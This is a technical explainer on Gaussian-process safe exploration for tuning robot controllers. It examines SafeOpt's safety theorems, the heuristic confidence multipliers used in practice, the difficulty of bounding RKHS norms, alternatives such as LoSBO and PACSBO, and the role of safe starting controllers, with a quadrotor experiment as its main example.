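# Why robot experiments with Gaussian-process safe exploration stayed safe: starting controllers, prior knowledge, engineering and formal guarantees

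## How a robot explores safely with a Gaussian process

Safe exploration is learning by trial on a real system while avoiding trials that break a safety constraint. In robotics, its main use is tuning controllers. A controller is the rule that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Nearly every controller has a few adjustable numbers, called parameters, which set things like how sharply a drone tilts for each metre of position error or how strongly it brakes on approach. Since 2015, researchers have let robots tune these parameters with algorithms that use a statistical model, the Gaussian process (GP), to predict which untried settings are safe. The algorithms come with a mathematical guarantee that, with high probability, no trial will be unsafe, and researchers report few or no failures in most published experiments. It is harder to tell how much of that record is due to the guarantee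 and how much to the engineering around it.

### Why tuning on real hardware is risky

An engineer can usually compute a first controller from a model of the robot. The model omits things such as friction, time delays or the manufacturer's sealed on-board software, so the engineer then adjusts the controller's parameters on the robot. Each adjustment needs a trial, which is one run of the robot with one choice of parameters. Some poor choices only make the robot sluggish, but others make it overshoot more with each correction, which can send a drone into a wall. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) point out in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* that such failures can seriously damage both the robot and its surroundings.

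Bayesian optimization automates the tuning. After each trial, it fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses the model to propose the next parameters. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, a review covering 110 hardware papers, that the engineer keeps a proven controller structure and typically leaves fewer than ten parameters open. Tens of trials may then be enough, whereas deep reinforcement learning, which trains a large neural network by trial and error, typically needs millions of interactions. The engineer therefore supplies a good deal of knowledge before the robot moves. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists both the controller structure and a GP prior among the method's requirements.

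A robot's most informative trial is usually far from anything it has tried before, which makes exploration risky. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) reports the first robot experiment with a safe variant of Bayesian optimization. On its quadrotor, ordinary Bayesian optimization would have started with parameters that make the drone unstable, because the model was most uncertain there. Constrained Bayesian optimization does not prevent this, because only the final answer has to satisfy the constraint and trials along the way may violate it. Safe Bayesian optimization requires every trial to satisfy the constraint.

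### What a Gaussian process predicts

Suppose each trial yields one score, and a score below a fixed safety threshold counts as a violation. The score is an unknown function of the parameters. A GP predicts that function's value at any parameter setting *a*, tried or untried, as a mean (the best guess) and a standard deviation (the uncertainty). After *n* trials with scores **y**ₙ, and with a prior guess of zero everywhere, the two predictions are

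$$\mu_n(a)=\mathbf{k}_n(a)\,(\mathbf{K}_n+\sigma_\omega^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\,\mathbf{y}_n$$

$$\sigma_n^2(a)=k(a,a)-\mathbf{k}_n(a)\,(\mathbf{K}_n+\sigma_\omega^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}_n(a)^{\mathsf T}$$

The kernel *k* gives how strongly the scores at two settings are related. The row **k**ₙ(*a*) relates the new setting to each past trial, the matrix **K**ₙ relates the past trials to one another, σ_ω² is the variance of the measurement noise, and **I** is the identity matrix.

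The mean is a weighted sum of past scores, and a past trial close to *a* normally counts for more. The variance starts at its prior value *k*(*a*,*a*) and shrinks as trials accumulate nearby. The variance formula doesn't include the scores, so with fixed settings the uncertainty depends on where the robot has made trials and not on their results. Surprising results leave it as narrow as expected ones would. How accurate the uncertainty is depends on the kernel.

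### Kernel, length scale and RKHS norm

Most safe-exploration work on robots uses a kernel from the Matérn family. For a single parameter, the usual member is

$$k(a,a')=\kappa^2\,(1+\sqrt{3}\,r)\,e^{-\sqrt{3}\,r},\qquad r=\frac{|a-a'|}{\ell}$$

where κ is the prior standard deviation, meaning the typical size of the scores before any data, and ℓ is the length scale. The length scale fixes how far apart two settings can be before their scores are nearly unrelated. At a quarter of a length scale the correlation is 0.93, at one length scale 0.48, and at two and a half only 0.07. A short length scale therefore expresses the assumption that the score may change quickly, and a trial then vouches only for its immediate neighbours.

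Ordinary Bayesian optimization commonly re-estimates these settings as data arrive. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2016) instead fixed them before the first trial, because estimating them from data that the algorithm itself has selected can give uncertainty bands that miss the true function. The settings are therefore prior knowledge that someone has to supply.

The safety theory also needs a measure of how irregular the unknown function is. Each kernel defines a family of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and assigns each function in it a number, the RKHS norm. The norm is large when a function takes large values or is not smooth, according to the monograph *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025). *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn et al., 2024) describes the norm for many common kernels as a generalized energy that penalizes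 rapid wiggling.

With the Matérn kernel above (κ = 1), consider the function of smallest norm that passes through +1 at one setting and −1 at another. Its norm is about 1.5 if the settings are two and a half length scales apart, but about 5.3 if they are only a quarter of a length scale apart. A function with a cliff, where a slightly higher gain makes a stable robot unstable, therefore has a large norm. The theory assumes that the user knows an upper limit on the norm, called the RKHS norm bound *B*.

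### One round of SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the algorithm from which most of the robot work descends. SafeOpt assumes that similar decisions bring similar rewards, so it can work outwards from one or more settings already known to be safe. The user must supply these settings, called the safe seed. The original version also takes a Lipschitz constant, a known limit on how steeply the function can change. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped that constant for the quadrotor and relied on the GP alone. The invented example below follows their version.

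A robot has one gain to tune. The search box, the range of values the algorithm may consider, runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The safety threshold is a score of 0. The GP has prior mean 0, prior standard deviation 1, noise standard deviation 0.1 and length scale 0.2. The safe seed is a gain of 0.40, which scores 1.5 in its trial.

The algorithm now computes a pessimistic value for every gain, the mean minus β standard deviations, and an optimistic value, the mean plus β standard deviations. The confidence multiplier β is 2 here.

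| Gain | Mean | Standard deviation | Pessimistic value | Optimistic value | In the safe set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (seed) | 1.49 | 0.10 | 1.29 | 1.68 | yes |
| 0.45 | 1.38 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 2.14 | yes |
| 0.49 | 1.21 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 2.38 | yes |
| 0.50 | 1.17 | 0.62 | −0.08 | 2.41 | no |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | −1.89 | 2.10 | no |

The safe set contains every gain whose pessimistic value reaches the threshold, here 0.31 to 0.49. SafeOpt chooses the next trial from the gains in this set that are potential maximizers or potential expanders. A potential maximizer is a safe gain that could still be the best, because its optimistic value is at least as high as the best pessimistic value, 1.29. After one trial, all nineteen safe gains qualify. A potential expander is a safe gain that could enlarge the safe set. To test a gain, the algorithm adds a hypothetical trial there that returns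 the optimistic value, recomputes the GP, and checks whether any excluded gain would join the safe set. The gain 0.49 is an expander, since a score of 2.38 there would add 0.50 and other gains.

SafeOpt selects the maximizer or expander with the widest gap between its optimistic and pessimistic values. The gap is 2.33 at both ends of the safe set and 0.40 at the seed, so the two ends tie. Suppose SafeOpt picks the upper end, 0.49, and the trial scores 1.8. With two data points in the GP, the safe set becomes 0.32 to 0.60, and the next trial goes to the new upper end. The lower end has moved in by one step because the scores now appear to fall in that direction. Sui and colleagues prevent the safe set from shrinking like this by keeping, for each gain, only the overlap of all its intervals so far. The quadrotor version drops this rule.

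The loop repeats until the user stops it or the remaining uncertainty is small enough. It may not find the best gain in the search box. If the true score dips below 0 between 0.70 and 0.80, a better gain at 0.90 should stay out of reach. Sui and colleagues therefore guarantee only the best setting that an algorithm can reach safely from the seed.

The bottom row of the table shows where much of the method's caution comes from. A gain of 0.90 is two and a half length scales from the only trial, so the GP's prediction there is almost the same as its prior, with a mean near 0, a standard deviation near 1, and a pessimistic value near −2. The algorithm therefore excludes this gain without any evidence that it is dangerous. This behavior depends on the prior mean the user chose. If it had been 2.5 with the same standard deviation, distant gains would have had a pessimistic value of about 0.5,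 and the algorithm would have classified all of them as safe without testing them.

### Why a trial stays safe

Suppose this robot completes thirty trials without a violation. The pessimistic values may have been right, meaning that the true score was at least that high wherever the robot made a trial. The theorem of Sui and colleagues covers this case. If the norm bound is valid, the noise is suitable, the seed is safe and β is computed from the theory, the theorem guarantees, with a probability the user chooses, that every trial in the run is safe.

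The same thirty trials could have gone well even if the model was wrong. The interval at 0.49 ran from 0.05 to 2.38, so a true score of 2.6 would have refuted the model without harming anything. Perhaps the seed was far from danger, and no gain in the search box scores below 0. The seed's score also affects how many gains are in the first safe set. If it had been 0.3 instead of 1.5, that set would have shrunk to 0.39 to 0.41, and with a score of exactly 0, no neighbouring gain would have passed. This is why Berkenkamp and colleagues had to set the threshold on the quadrotor below the initial controller's performance.

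Cautious settings have a similar effect. Halving the length scale in the example shrinks the first safe set to 0.36–0.44, while doubling it widens the set to 0.22–0.58. Raising β to 3 gives 0.34–0.46. None of these changes alters the robot itself. The shorter length scale slows progress but leaves more room for error, whether or not the norm bound holds.

The choice of constraint may also explain why the robot stayed safe. If a score of 0 means a slow response in the middle of an empty room, the threshold is far from the point where physical harm begins, and even a violation would break nothing. Alternatively, a backup controller, an emergency stop or a person with a hand on the switch may have intervened during a trial. Whether such an intervention counts as a violation depends on the experimenters' definition.

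The published experiments leave all these explanations open because they seldom met the theorem's conditions. Fiedler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the theoretical β with a rule of thumb. This invalidates the guarantee, though they acknowledge the experiments' reported success. In 2026, Stenger and colleagues found that most applications still used a constant of 2 or 3, though they judged that such values may give usefully cautious behaviour.

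How to prepare a new robot for safe exploration depends on why earlier robots stayed safe. A theorem applies to any robot that satisfies its assumptions, but a well-chosen seed or length scale is specific to one robot and one task. Stenger and colleagues concede that it is not always clear how to set the GP for a truly unknown function. Where a single failure is unacceptable, a team also cannot find a good β by experiment because, as Fiedler and colleagues stress, the safety requirement already applies to the first trial. If earlier robots stayed safe mainly because their seeds were good, the effort should go into choosing the seed. If a backup controller or an alert operator prevented failures, a team that copies only the algorithm takes on a risk that the published violation counts do not measure.

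## What the safety theorems require and what the robots ran

A safety guarantee applies to a robot when the system and the settings used satisfy every assumption of the theorem. If one assumption fails, the robot may still stay safe, but the theorem no longer explains why. A guarantee can also apply without anyone knowing it, for instance when a team guesses a norm bound that happens to be large enough. For each experiment, it therefore matters both whether the assumptions held and whether anyone had good reason to believe so before the first trial.

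### The theorem and its premises

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove a version of the SafeOpt theorem that covers a performance score and any number of separate safety constraints. It has these premises:

- The safe seed contains at least one controller, and every controller in it satisfies every constraint.
- The unknown functions have an RKHS norm of at most *B*, as measured by the kernel that the GP uses.
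- The measurement noise is sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution whose standard deviation σ the user knows.
- The algorithm computes the confidence multiplier from *B*, the noise and the information gained:

$$\beta_n = B + 4\sigma\sqrt{\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}$$

Here δ is the failure probability that the user accepts. The information gain γₙ is the most that measurements before trial *n* could have revealed about the unknown functions, over all possible choices of trials.

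Under these premises, the probability that every trial satisfies every constraint is at least 1 − δ, however long the run lasts. This is because β is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the GP's intervals contain the true functions at all parameter settings and after all trials. When they do, every setting in the safe set satisfies the constraints.

The probability is over the measurement noise alone. The unknown function is fixed, and Berkenkamp and colleagues note that an adversary could have chosen it, provided its norm stays within *B*, so a 99 percent guarantee must hold for each such function separately. An algorithm that is safe in 99 percent of runs averaged over many functions, but fails in a third of runs on one of them, does not meet this standard.

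The theorem also assumes that the function stays the same from trial to trial, but on a real robot it can change. Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, tested this on a small Crazyflie quadcopter. Partway through each run, they multiplied the gains of its inner attitude controller by 0.4, which has the same effect as giving the controller a wrong moment of inertia. Two of ten runs crashed when SafeOpt was still exploring at the change, and two of ten crashed when it had already settled on a controller. In a simulated version with a milder change, the exploring SafeOpt crashed in all 50 runs. Parameters that had been safe had become unsafe, but the GP still relied on the old trials.

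The list above omits the original SafeOpt's Lipschitz constant, as do many robot experiments, but the safety guarantee holds without it. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that every trial remains safe with the same probability when the algorithm builds its safe set from the GP's pessimistic values alone. Dropping the constant loses only the proof that the algorithm eventually explores everything it could safely reach.

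### How large β has to be

The information gain is awkward to compute. Fiedler and colleagues therefore took from a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori a bound that needs only the trials made so far:

$$\beta = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\frac{\det(\mathbf{I}+\mathbf{K}/\lambda)}{\delta}\right)}$$

*R* is the limit on the noise (σ in the earlier formula), λ is the noise variance entered in the GP, and **K** holds the kernel values between past trials. For a single observation with prior variance 1, *R* = √λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the determinant is 1 + 1/0.01 = 101. Twice the logarithm of 101/0.01 is 18.4, and the square root of that is 4.3, so β must be about *B* + 4.3. Just below this formula, Fiedler and colleagues equate it with an older bound that does not double the determinant's logarithm and gives *B* + 3.7. The printed formula seems to be missing a square root on the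 determinant, but this makes β larger and therefore more cautious.

The *B* in the sum covers the GP's possible error in estimating the function between trials, and the rest covers the noise. The noise part grows with more data. It rises from 4.3 to 5.0 after thirty trials at the same setting, and to 16.9 after thirty trials at settings so far apart that their scores are unrelated.

The safe seed of the invented robot with one gain scored 1.5. Under that robot's kernel, a function that reaches 1.5 anywhere has a norm of at least 1.5, so β has to be at least 5.8. The first safe set then shrinks from the nineteen gains allowed by β = 2 to five, running from 0.38 to 0.42.

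### What the experimenters chose, and their reasons

In their 2015–16 quadrotor work, Berkenkamp and colleagues used β = 2 and no Lipschitz constant, and none of the 30 trials in their first experiment fell below the threshold. They had set the noise standard deviation to twice the prior standard deviation. If that setting matched the real noise, the computable formula gives *B* + 3.1 as the multiplier needed after the first trial for a 99 percent guarantee. Their multiplier of 2 is too small even if *B* is zero, so they had no such guarantee.

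They acknowledge that their practical changes give up some of the theory. They write that the theoretical β "may be impractically conservative for experiments". Replacing the worst-case information gain with the information actually gained so far is a milder remedy they mention, and it keeps the guarantee. They also suggest a constant β, depending on the application, which they explain roughly limits the failure probability of each trial instead of the whole run.

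A limit on the risk of each trial can allow a much larger risk over a whole run. If the GP's normal distribution were accurate, a setting exactly at the edge of the safe set would have a 2.3 percent chance of being unsafe with β = 2, and 0.13 percent with β = 3. Thirty independent trials, all at the edge, would then have about a 50 percent chance of at least one violation with β = 2, and 4 percent with β = 3. These figures are pessimistic because trials further inside the safe set carry less risk. They also assume that the robot's function is a typical draw from the GP, which the theorem does not require.

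Later teams made similar choices. According to a survey by Fiedler and colleagues, the 2021 experiments with GoSafe, a SafeOpt variant that can use a backup controller, set β = 3. They were run on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor-driven arm must keep upright. The survey lists β = 4 for a 2022 successor. In 2023, Holzapfel and colleagues used β = 2 on their quadcopters, again without a Lipschitz constant in the safe set. They say they chose this value because it is common in the literature and makes learning faster, which they needed because the batteries last only a short time. They mention that a β that grows with the logarithm of time is more conservative and can improve safety.

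These are sensible engineering reasons, but none of them concerns whether the intervals contain the true function. Appealing to common use also means relying on earlier experiments that had no stronger basis. Fiedler and colleagues infer from the description in the original 2015 SafeOpt paper that even its experiments used some rule of thumb in place of the theoretical β. In 2024 they claimed that every known implementation had done the same, though several of the algorithms described below have since departed from this practice. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest a technical cause. The first theoretical bound has large numerical constants, and the improved one that followed can be difficult to evaluate.

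### Testing a heuristic β and a wrong norm bound

Fiedler and colleagues examined whether the shortcut leads to unsafe trials, using artificial functions whose norm they knew. In the first test they generated 100 random functions with norm 10. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy points, fitted a GP with the correct kernel, and checked whether the intervals with β = 2 contained the whole function. On average, the intervals failed to do so for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation of 3,882 suggests that the failures were concentrated in some of the functions, where nearly every data set failed. The test was severe because the data came from only one quarter of the range over which the intervals had to hold.

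A wrong interval does not always cause an unsafe trial, so they also ran SafeOpt itself. They set each function's safety threshold slightly below its average value, so that part of the range was safe and part unsafe, and gave the algorithm a slightly cautious Lipschitz constant. They ran it 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run. On the worst function, SafeOpt with β = 2 violated the safety threshold in 2,862 runs.

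Their remedy for the heuristic is Real-β-SafeOpt, which is the original algorithm with β computed from the formula above. With the true norm and δ = 0.01 it produced no violations at all. They then gave it a norm bound of 2.5 where the truth was 10, and 1,338 of the 10,000 runs on the worst function had violations. The averages over all 100 functions are much lower:

| Setting | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
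|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| *B* = 2.5 (too small) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| *B* = 10 (true norm) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| *B* = 20 (twice the norm) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

The performance column shows how far the value of the final choice had risen from the threshold towards the best possible value. LoSBO, described later, is an algorithm that does not need *B*.

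With the norm bound of 2.5, the average violation rate is below the promised 1 percent, while the worst function has more than thirteen times that rate. An experimenter has one robot and cannot tell whether its function resembles the average or the worst case.

With β = 2, about 96 percent of runs were free of violations even though no guarantee applied. At that rate, the chance of seeing no violations in ten runs is about two in three. The rate does not carry over to robots, because these runs used random curves. Still, a few clean runs are weak evidence that the intervals were valid.

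Fiedler and colleagues decline to compare Real-β-SafeOpt's performance with that of heuristic versions, because they think the two solve different problems. A team that takes its constant from earlier papers, for example, is doing what they call "a form of cautious BO", without the strict requirement that Real-β-SafeOpt tries to meet.

### Why nobody can supply *B*, and why a huge one does not help

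Real-β-SafeOpt removes the heuristic multiplier but keeps the norm bound. The user also has to vouch for the kernel and the noise limit. Engineers can often judge the noise from repeated measurements, but the norm is harder to judge.

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the many exact mathematical descriptions of the RKHS norm for one that an engineer could use. Some express the norm as the limit of calculations on finitely many points, but these need exact function values and approach the norm from below, whereas safety needs an upper bound. Others, such as the energy description, help in understanding the norm, but the researchers know of no realistic case where someone has turned ordinary engineering knowledge into a number for it. In 2025 they told control engineers that nobody can at present ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as safety depends on a norm bound.

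If *B* is set very high, the algorithm stays safe because it stops exploring. In the one-gain example, *B* = 10 gives β = 14.3 after the first trial, and only the seed passes the safety test. The robot has to repeat the seed trial before a neighbouring gain can join the safe set. With *B* = 20, no neighbour ever joins. However often the robot repeats the seed trial and scores 1.5, the kernel leaves an uncertainty of 0.084 one step away. Multiplying that uncertainty by β, which is now above 24, gives more than the distance between the score and the threshold. In the table, doubling the true norm had the same effect, raising the share of runs that never started from 30 to 68 percent.

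Even the correct norm can be a poor guide to how cautious the algorithm should be, because it covers the whole search box, including the dangerous part. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, illustrate this with a system whose state is multiplied by a number *a* at every step. With *a* = 0.9999 the state settles, and with *a* = 1.0001 it grows exponentially. A reward based on the distance from rest drops sharply between these two values, so its norm is large. The drop is where the robot must never go, but it determines how cautious the algorithm has to be everywhere else. A cautious user could also still choose too small a value for the norm, because nobody knows how large is large enough for a given robot.

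### A limit on the slope in place of the norm

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, is the answer that Fiedler and colleagues propose. The GP still suggests where to look, but it no longer decides what is safe. A new setting *x* joins the safe set only if some past trial at *x*ᵢ with score *y*ᵢ satisfies

$$y_i - E - L\,d(x_i,x) \ge h$$

where *E* is a limit on the size of the noise, *L* a limit on how steeply the function can change, *d* the distance between the settings, and *h* the safety threshold. In the one-gain example with *E* = 0.2 and *L* = 10, the seed's score of 1.5 vouches for every gain within 0.13 of it, from 0.27 to 0.53. If both limits are correct and the seed is safe, every trial is safe with certainty. The user can change β or the kernel during the run without putting the robot at risk. In the tests, LoSBO with β = 2 had no violations and the best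 final performance.

These gains come without a proof that the algorithm explores everything it could. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it would get stuck on some unusual functions, although they encountered none. The noise must also have a hard limit, which a normal distribution does not have. They recommend setting *E* to twice that limit, because otherwise unlucky noise can make a safe trial look like a violation and trigger an unnecessary emergency stop.

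The remaining assumptions are therefore *L* and *E*, which an engineer can at least begin to justify. Fiedler and colleagues suggested in 2025 that *L* could come from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation, and said that practitioners must judge this case by case. Estimating *L* on the robot does not solve the problem, as their 2024 paper explains, because the trials needed for the estimate would already have to be safe. Tokmak and colleagues object that *L* is usually unknown too and about as hard to estimate as the norm. The runaway example supports their objection, because a limit that covers the jump between 0.9999 and 1.0001 is so large that one trial can establish the safety of almost no nearby settings. LoSBO makes the missing knowledge easier to discuss, but that knowledge may be just as hard to obtain for a robot that abruptly becomes unstable somewhere in its search box.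 The published tests of LoSBO use synthetic and benchmark functions. In 2025 Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe described the tuning of a car's tracking controller as ongoing work.

### Estimating the norm from data

A group around Abdullah Tokmak and Dominik Baumann kept the norm and tried to learn it during the run. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) starts from the observation that the norm of the GP's mean rises towards the true norm as trials accumulate. Using this norm directly would be unsafe because it underestimates the true one, so they trained a small neural network on artificial functions with known norms to predict the value it would eventually reach.

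The algorithm then checks the network's prediction statistically. It generates random functions that agree with the robot's data up to noise, averages their norms, and adds a margin because the number of functions is finite. If the prediction is below this total, the algorithm generates more functions, and eventually raises the prediction by a safety factor. With few trials, the random functions vary widely, so the estimate is cautious. In one toy case with a true norm of 1, the check accepted only values above 5.71 after five samples, 2.96 after twenty and 1.71 after fifty.

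The check is valid if the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the robot's function. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for some functions, especially those with a very large norm when there are few data and the user has given the random functions too narrow a range of coefficients. The user no longer guesses *B* but still chooses that range. When they deliberately made the range too narrow in a simulation, the algorithm stayed safe, while SafeOpt with a wrong *B* did not. They attribute this to the network's prediction and acknowledge that the formal bound loses its value in such a case. Their theorem concerns the norm estimate, and they left to later work the proof that the whole algorithm is safe. PACSBO ran 15 trials on a real Furuta pendulum without a failure.

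The 2025 paper by Tokmak and colleagues supplies the missing proof. Instead of averaging, the algorithm generates 1,000 random functions, sets aside a limited number of those with the largest norms, and takes the largest remaining norm as *B*. With the settings in their experiments, the theorem guarantees a run without violations with probability 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 percent. This guarantee holds with 99 percent confidence, because it depends on which random functions the computer generated. In a numerical check on 200 artificial functions, the estimate fell below the true norm twice, well within the permitted rate. The algorithm also tuned controllers in six simulated robot tasks without violations, while SafeOpt often violated the constraint when given a small norm and mostly stalled or explored too cautiously when given a large one. On the real pendulum, all 30 trials were safe.

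In one respect, the proof needs a stronger assumption than a norm bound. It treats the norm of the robot's function as a random draw from the same source as the norms of the computer's random functions. The paper acknowledges that the robot's function is fixed by nature and that nobody can sample from nature's source. The random functions therefore act as a prior belief, which puts the method "essentially" in a Bayesian setting. The check on 200 artificial functions cannot test the assumption, because those functions were similar in kind to the random ones. A real test would compare the random functions with score functions measured on many comparable robots, which a team with one new robot does not have.

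The meaning of the guarantee has also changed. The SafeOpt theorem covers every function within the norm bound, including the worst, while the 2025 theorem covers functions that are typical of the sampling procedure. The newer guarantee may be more useful to practitioners, but it gives less protection for an unusual robot.

### Bounds from sampled functions

The most recent proposal, *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026), uses neither the norm nor β. It describes the unknown function as a sum of fixed building blocks with random coefficients. The user chooses the blocks and the distribution of the coefficients. After each trial, the computer generates many such functions, adjusts each to agree with the data, and takes the lowest value at every setting as the pessimistic value and the highest as the optimistic one.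 The blocks may include jumps, so the method can represent a sudden loss of stability, which an ordinary kernel handles badly.

The theory gives the number of functions the computer must sample. In an example with 1,000 possible settings, the classical result required 21,338. A refinement bases the number on how many of the sampled functions touch the upper or lower edge of the band. Only a few dozen did, so 674 functions were enough in the final round. The refinement also made the band narrower over most of the range.

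In the hardware test, the algorithm tuned two gains of a Furuta pendulum's controller, with limits of 90 degrees on the arm's angle and 45 degrees on the rod's. It ran 20 trials from one safe starting controller and violated neither limit. The theorem behind this run is weaker than its predecessors in that it covers only one trial at a time. With the paper's standard setting, it guarantees that each next trial is safe with a probability of at least 90 percent. If each of the 20 trials had exactly that chance, independently of the others, all 20 would be safe about 12 percent of the time. The pendulum therefore did better than the theorem guarantees. The bounds may be much more cautious than the theorem requires, or something outside the theorem may have kept the pendulum safe, and the experiment included no comparison that could distinguish these explanations.

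The engineer still has to choose the blocks and coefficients. Tokmak and colleagues state that the guarantee depends on this modelling choice, and that the way they fit the random functions to the data generally differs from a proper Bayesian update. They leave the question of how the method behaves when the model is wrong to future work. For the pendulum, they built the blocks from the Matérn kernel and set the length scale and the spread of the coefficients themselves. An engineer can plot sampled functions and judge whether they look plausible, which is easier than judging a norm. But the engineer must also judge them beyond the stability limit, where there are no trials to compare them with.

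## Safe starting controllers and search limits

Nobody can yet check a norm bound on a real robot, but a team can check the starting controller by running it. Newer methods still need one. Tokmak and colleagues replaced the norm with sampled functions in 2026 but still assume that the algorithm is given at least one setting that satisfies every constraint. The starting controller may therefore explain part of the safety record that teams credit to the theorem.

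### The seed, the search box and the backup controller

The safe seed, S₀, is a set of one or more parameter settings that the team must know, before the first trial, all satisfy every constraint on the real robot. According to Fiedler and colleagues, a safe algorithm starts from two pieces of knowledge, the seed and an initial model of the unknown function. The seed is often a single controller that performs poorly but doesn't fail. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that such a controller can often be found using a simulation or domain knowledge.

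In the 2016 version of SafeOpt, the safe set consists of the seed settings, S₀, plus every setting whose lower confidence bounds meet the safety threshold. A seed setting therefore stays in the safe set even if its later trials score below the threshold, so the algorithm cannot correct the mistake if the engineer wrongly judged that setting safe.

The theorem doesn't require every setting in the search box to be safe, so the box can include dangerous ones. But if an engineer makes the box small enough to contain only safe settings, no trial can cause a violation, however wrong the GP is.

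A backup controller takes over during a trial. The seed controller only has to complete a normal trial from the normal starting position, while a backup has to rescue the robot from whatever state a bad trial has left it in. The same controller can do both. In GoSafeOpt, a successor of GoSafe, the first backups are the seed controllers, paired with the starting position.

### How the seed limits what the robot can reach

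The seed also limits the result, since SafeOpt promises only the best setting that it can reach safely from there. Berkenkamp and colleagues define this reachable region by asking what an ideal algorithm could achieve if it knew each constraint function *g* to within an error ε on the settings already classified as safe. With a slope limit *L*, it could add a new setting *a* if some safe setting *a′* satisfies

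$$g(a')-\varepsilon-L\,\lVert a-a'\rVert\ge 0$$

With several constraints, each one has to pass this test. Repeating the step until nothing new joins gives the reachable region.

In the invented one-gain robot, the seed at 0.40 scores 1.5. With *L* = 10 and ε = 0.1, the algorithm can certify gains up to 0.54 as safe. If 0.54 scores 1.2, it can then certify gains up to 0.65. Each additional 0.01 of gain requires another 0.1 of score, so the expansion stops where scores fall below 0.2. It also can't cross a stretch of unsafe gains, because a score high enough to certify the far side would break the slope limit. With two or more parameters, the algorithm may find a way around the unsafe stretch.

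*Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Widmer, Kang and colleagues, 2023) shows this limit on a simulated pendulum with two gains. After 150 trials, SafeOpt had explored only the safe region around its starting point. GoSafeOpt, which can also test settings outside the safe set with a backup ready, found separate safe regions and came closer to the best setting.

### Three positions for a seed

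Suppose first that the one-gain robot is safe at every gain from 0.10 to 0.80, so the seed at 0.40 is far from the unsafe gains. With β = 2, the first safe set runs from 0.31 to 0.49. Lowering β to 1 widens it to run from 0.23 to 0.57, but every gain in it is still safe, so an overconfident model does no harm at this stage. This distance protects the robot only until the algorithm gets near the border of the safe region, but a short run may end before then.

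Now suppose the seed is close to a cliff. It still scores 1.5 at 0.40, but the true score drops sharply just above 0.45 and is −1 at 0.49. With β = 2, the first safe set again runs from 0.31 to 0.49, and its two ends tie for the next trial. If the algorithm breaks ties at random, its first step has a 50% chance of causing a violation, although the seed was safe and its score did not reveal the cliff.

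Choosing β as the theorem requires would have prevented this. A function that takes the values 1.5 and −1 at those two gains has a norm of at least 4.1, so β has to be at least 8.4 for a 99 percent guarantee. The first safe set then contains only the gains from 0.39 to 0.41. A valid β therefore matters far more near a sharp drop in the function than in the middle of a wide safe region, but the team can't tell from the seed trial which situation it is in.

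An algorithm can also stay safe by never leaving its seed, as in 30 percent of the 2024 test runs with the correct norm. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which tunes mobile networks, warns that this can happen when a poor initial set is combined with a cautious exploration setting. A violation count therefore means little without measuring how far the search moved from the seed or how much performance improved.

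### The quadrotor and its two gains

The 2015 quadrotor experiment used a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned the part of its controller that handles position in one horizontal direction, while separate controllers stabilized the other directions and the heading. At each moment *k*, the controller computed a desired pitch angle

$$u_k=k_1(x_k-r_k)+k_2\,\dot{x}_k$$

from the distance to the target position *r* and the current velocity. The drone's sealed on-board controller then tried to produce that angle. An overhead camera system measured the motion. In each trial, the drone had to move one metre to a new position, and the score summed up its errors and control effort over five seconds.

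The search box ran from −0.6 to 0.1 for both gains, divided into 10,000 combinations. The seed controller, with both gains at −0.4, flew stably but poorly. Lowering the gains further, toward the box's limit of −0.6, made the drone unstable. The team had also deliberately included positive gains that were certain to crash the drone. In a simple model where pitch sets acceleration, a positive *k*₁ pushes the drone away from its target and a positive *k*₂ amplifies its speed.

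The limits of the search box can't explain why the experiment stayed safe. Combinations with at least one positive gain fill 27 percent of the box. If all of these are dangerous, thirty random trials would almost certainly have included one. If only combinations with two positive gains are dangerous, the chance of including one would still have been 46 percent. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that in practice one would exclude settings already known to be unsafe, so the box may contribute more to safety in ordinary applications than it did here.

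The team set the safety threshold slightly below the initial controller's performance, using 95 percent of that controller's cost as a reference. The paper's printed formula counts costs as negative numbers, which puts the initial controller below the threshold, so the description in words is the better guide. A violation meant flying noticeably worse than the initial controller, which is still far from crashing.

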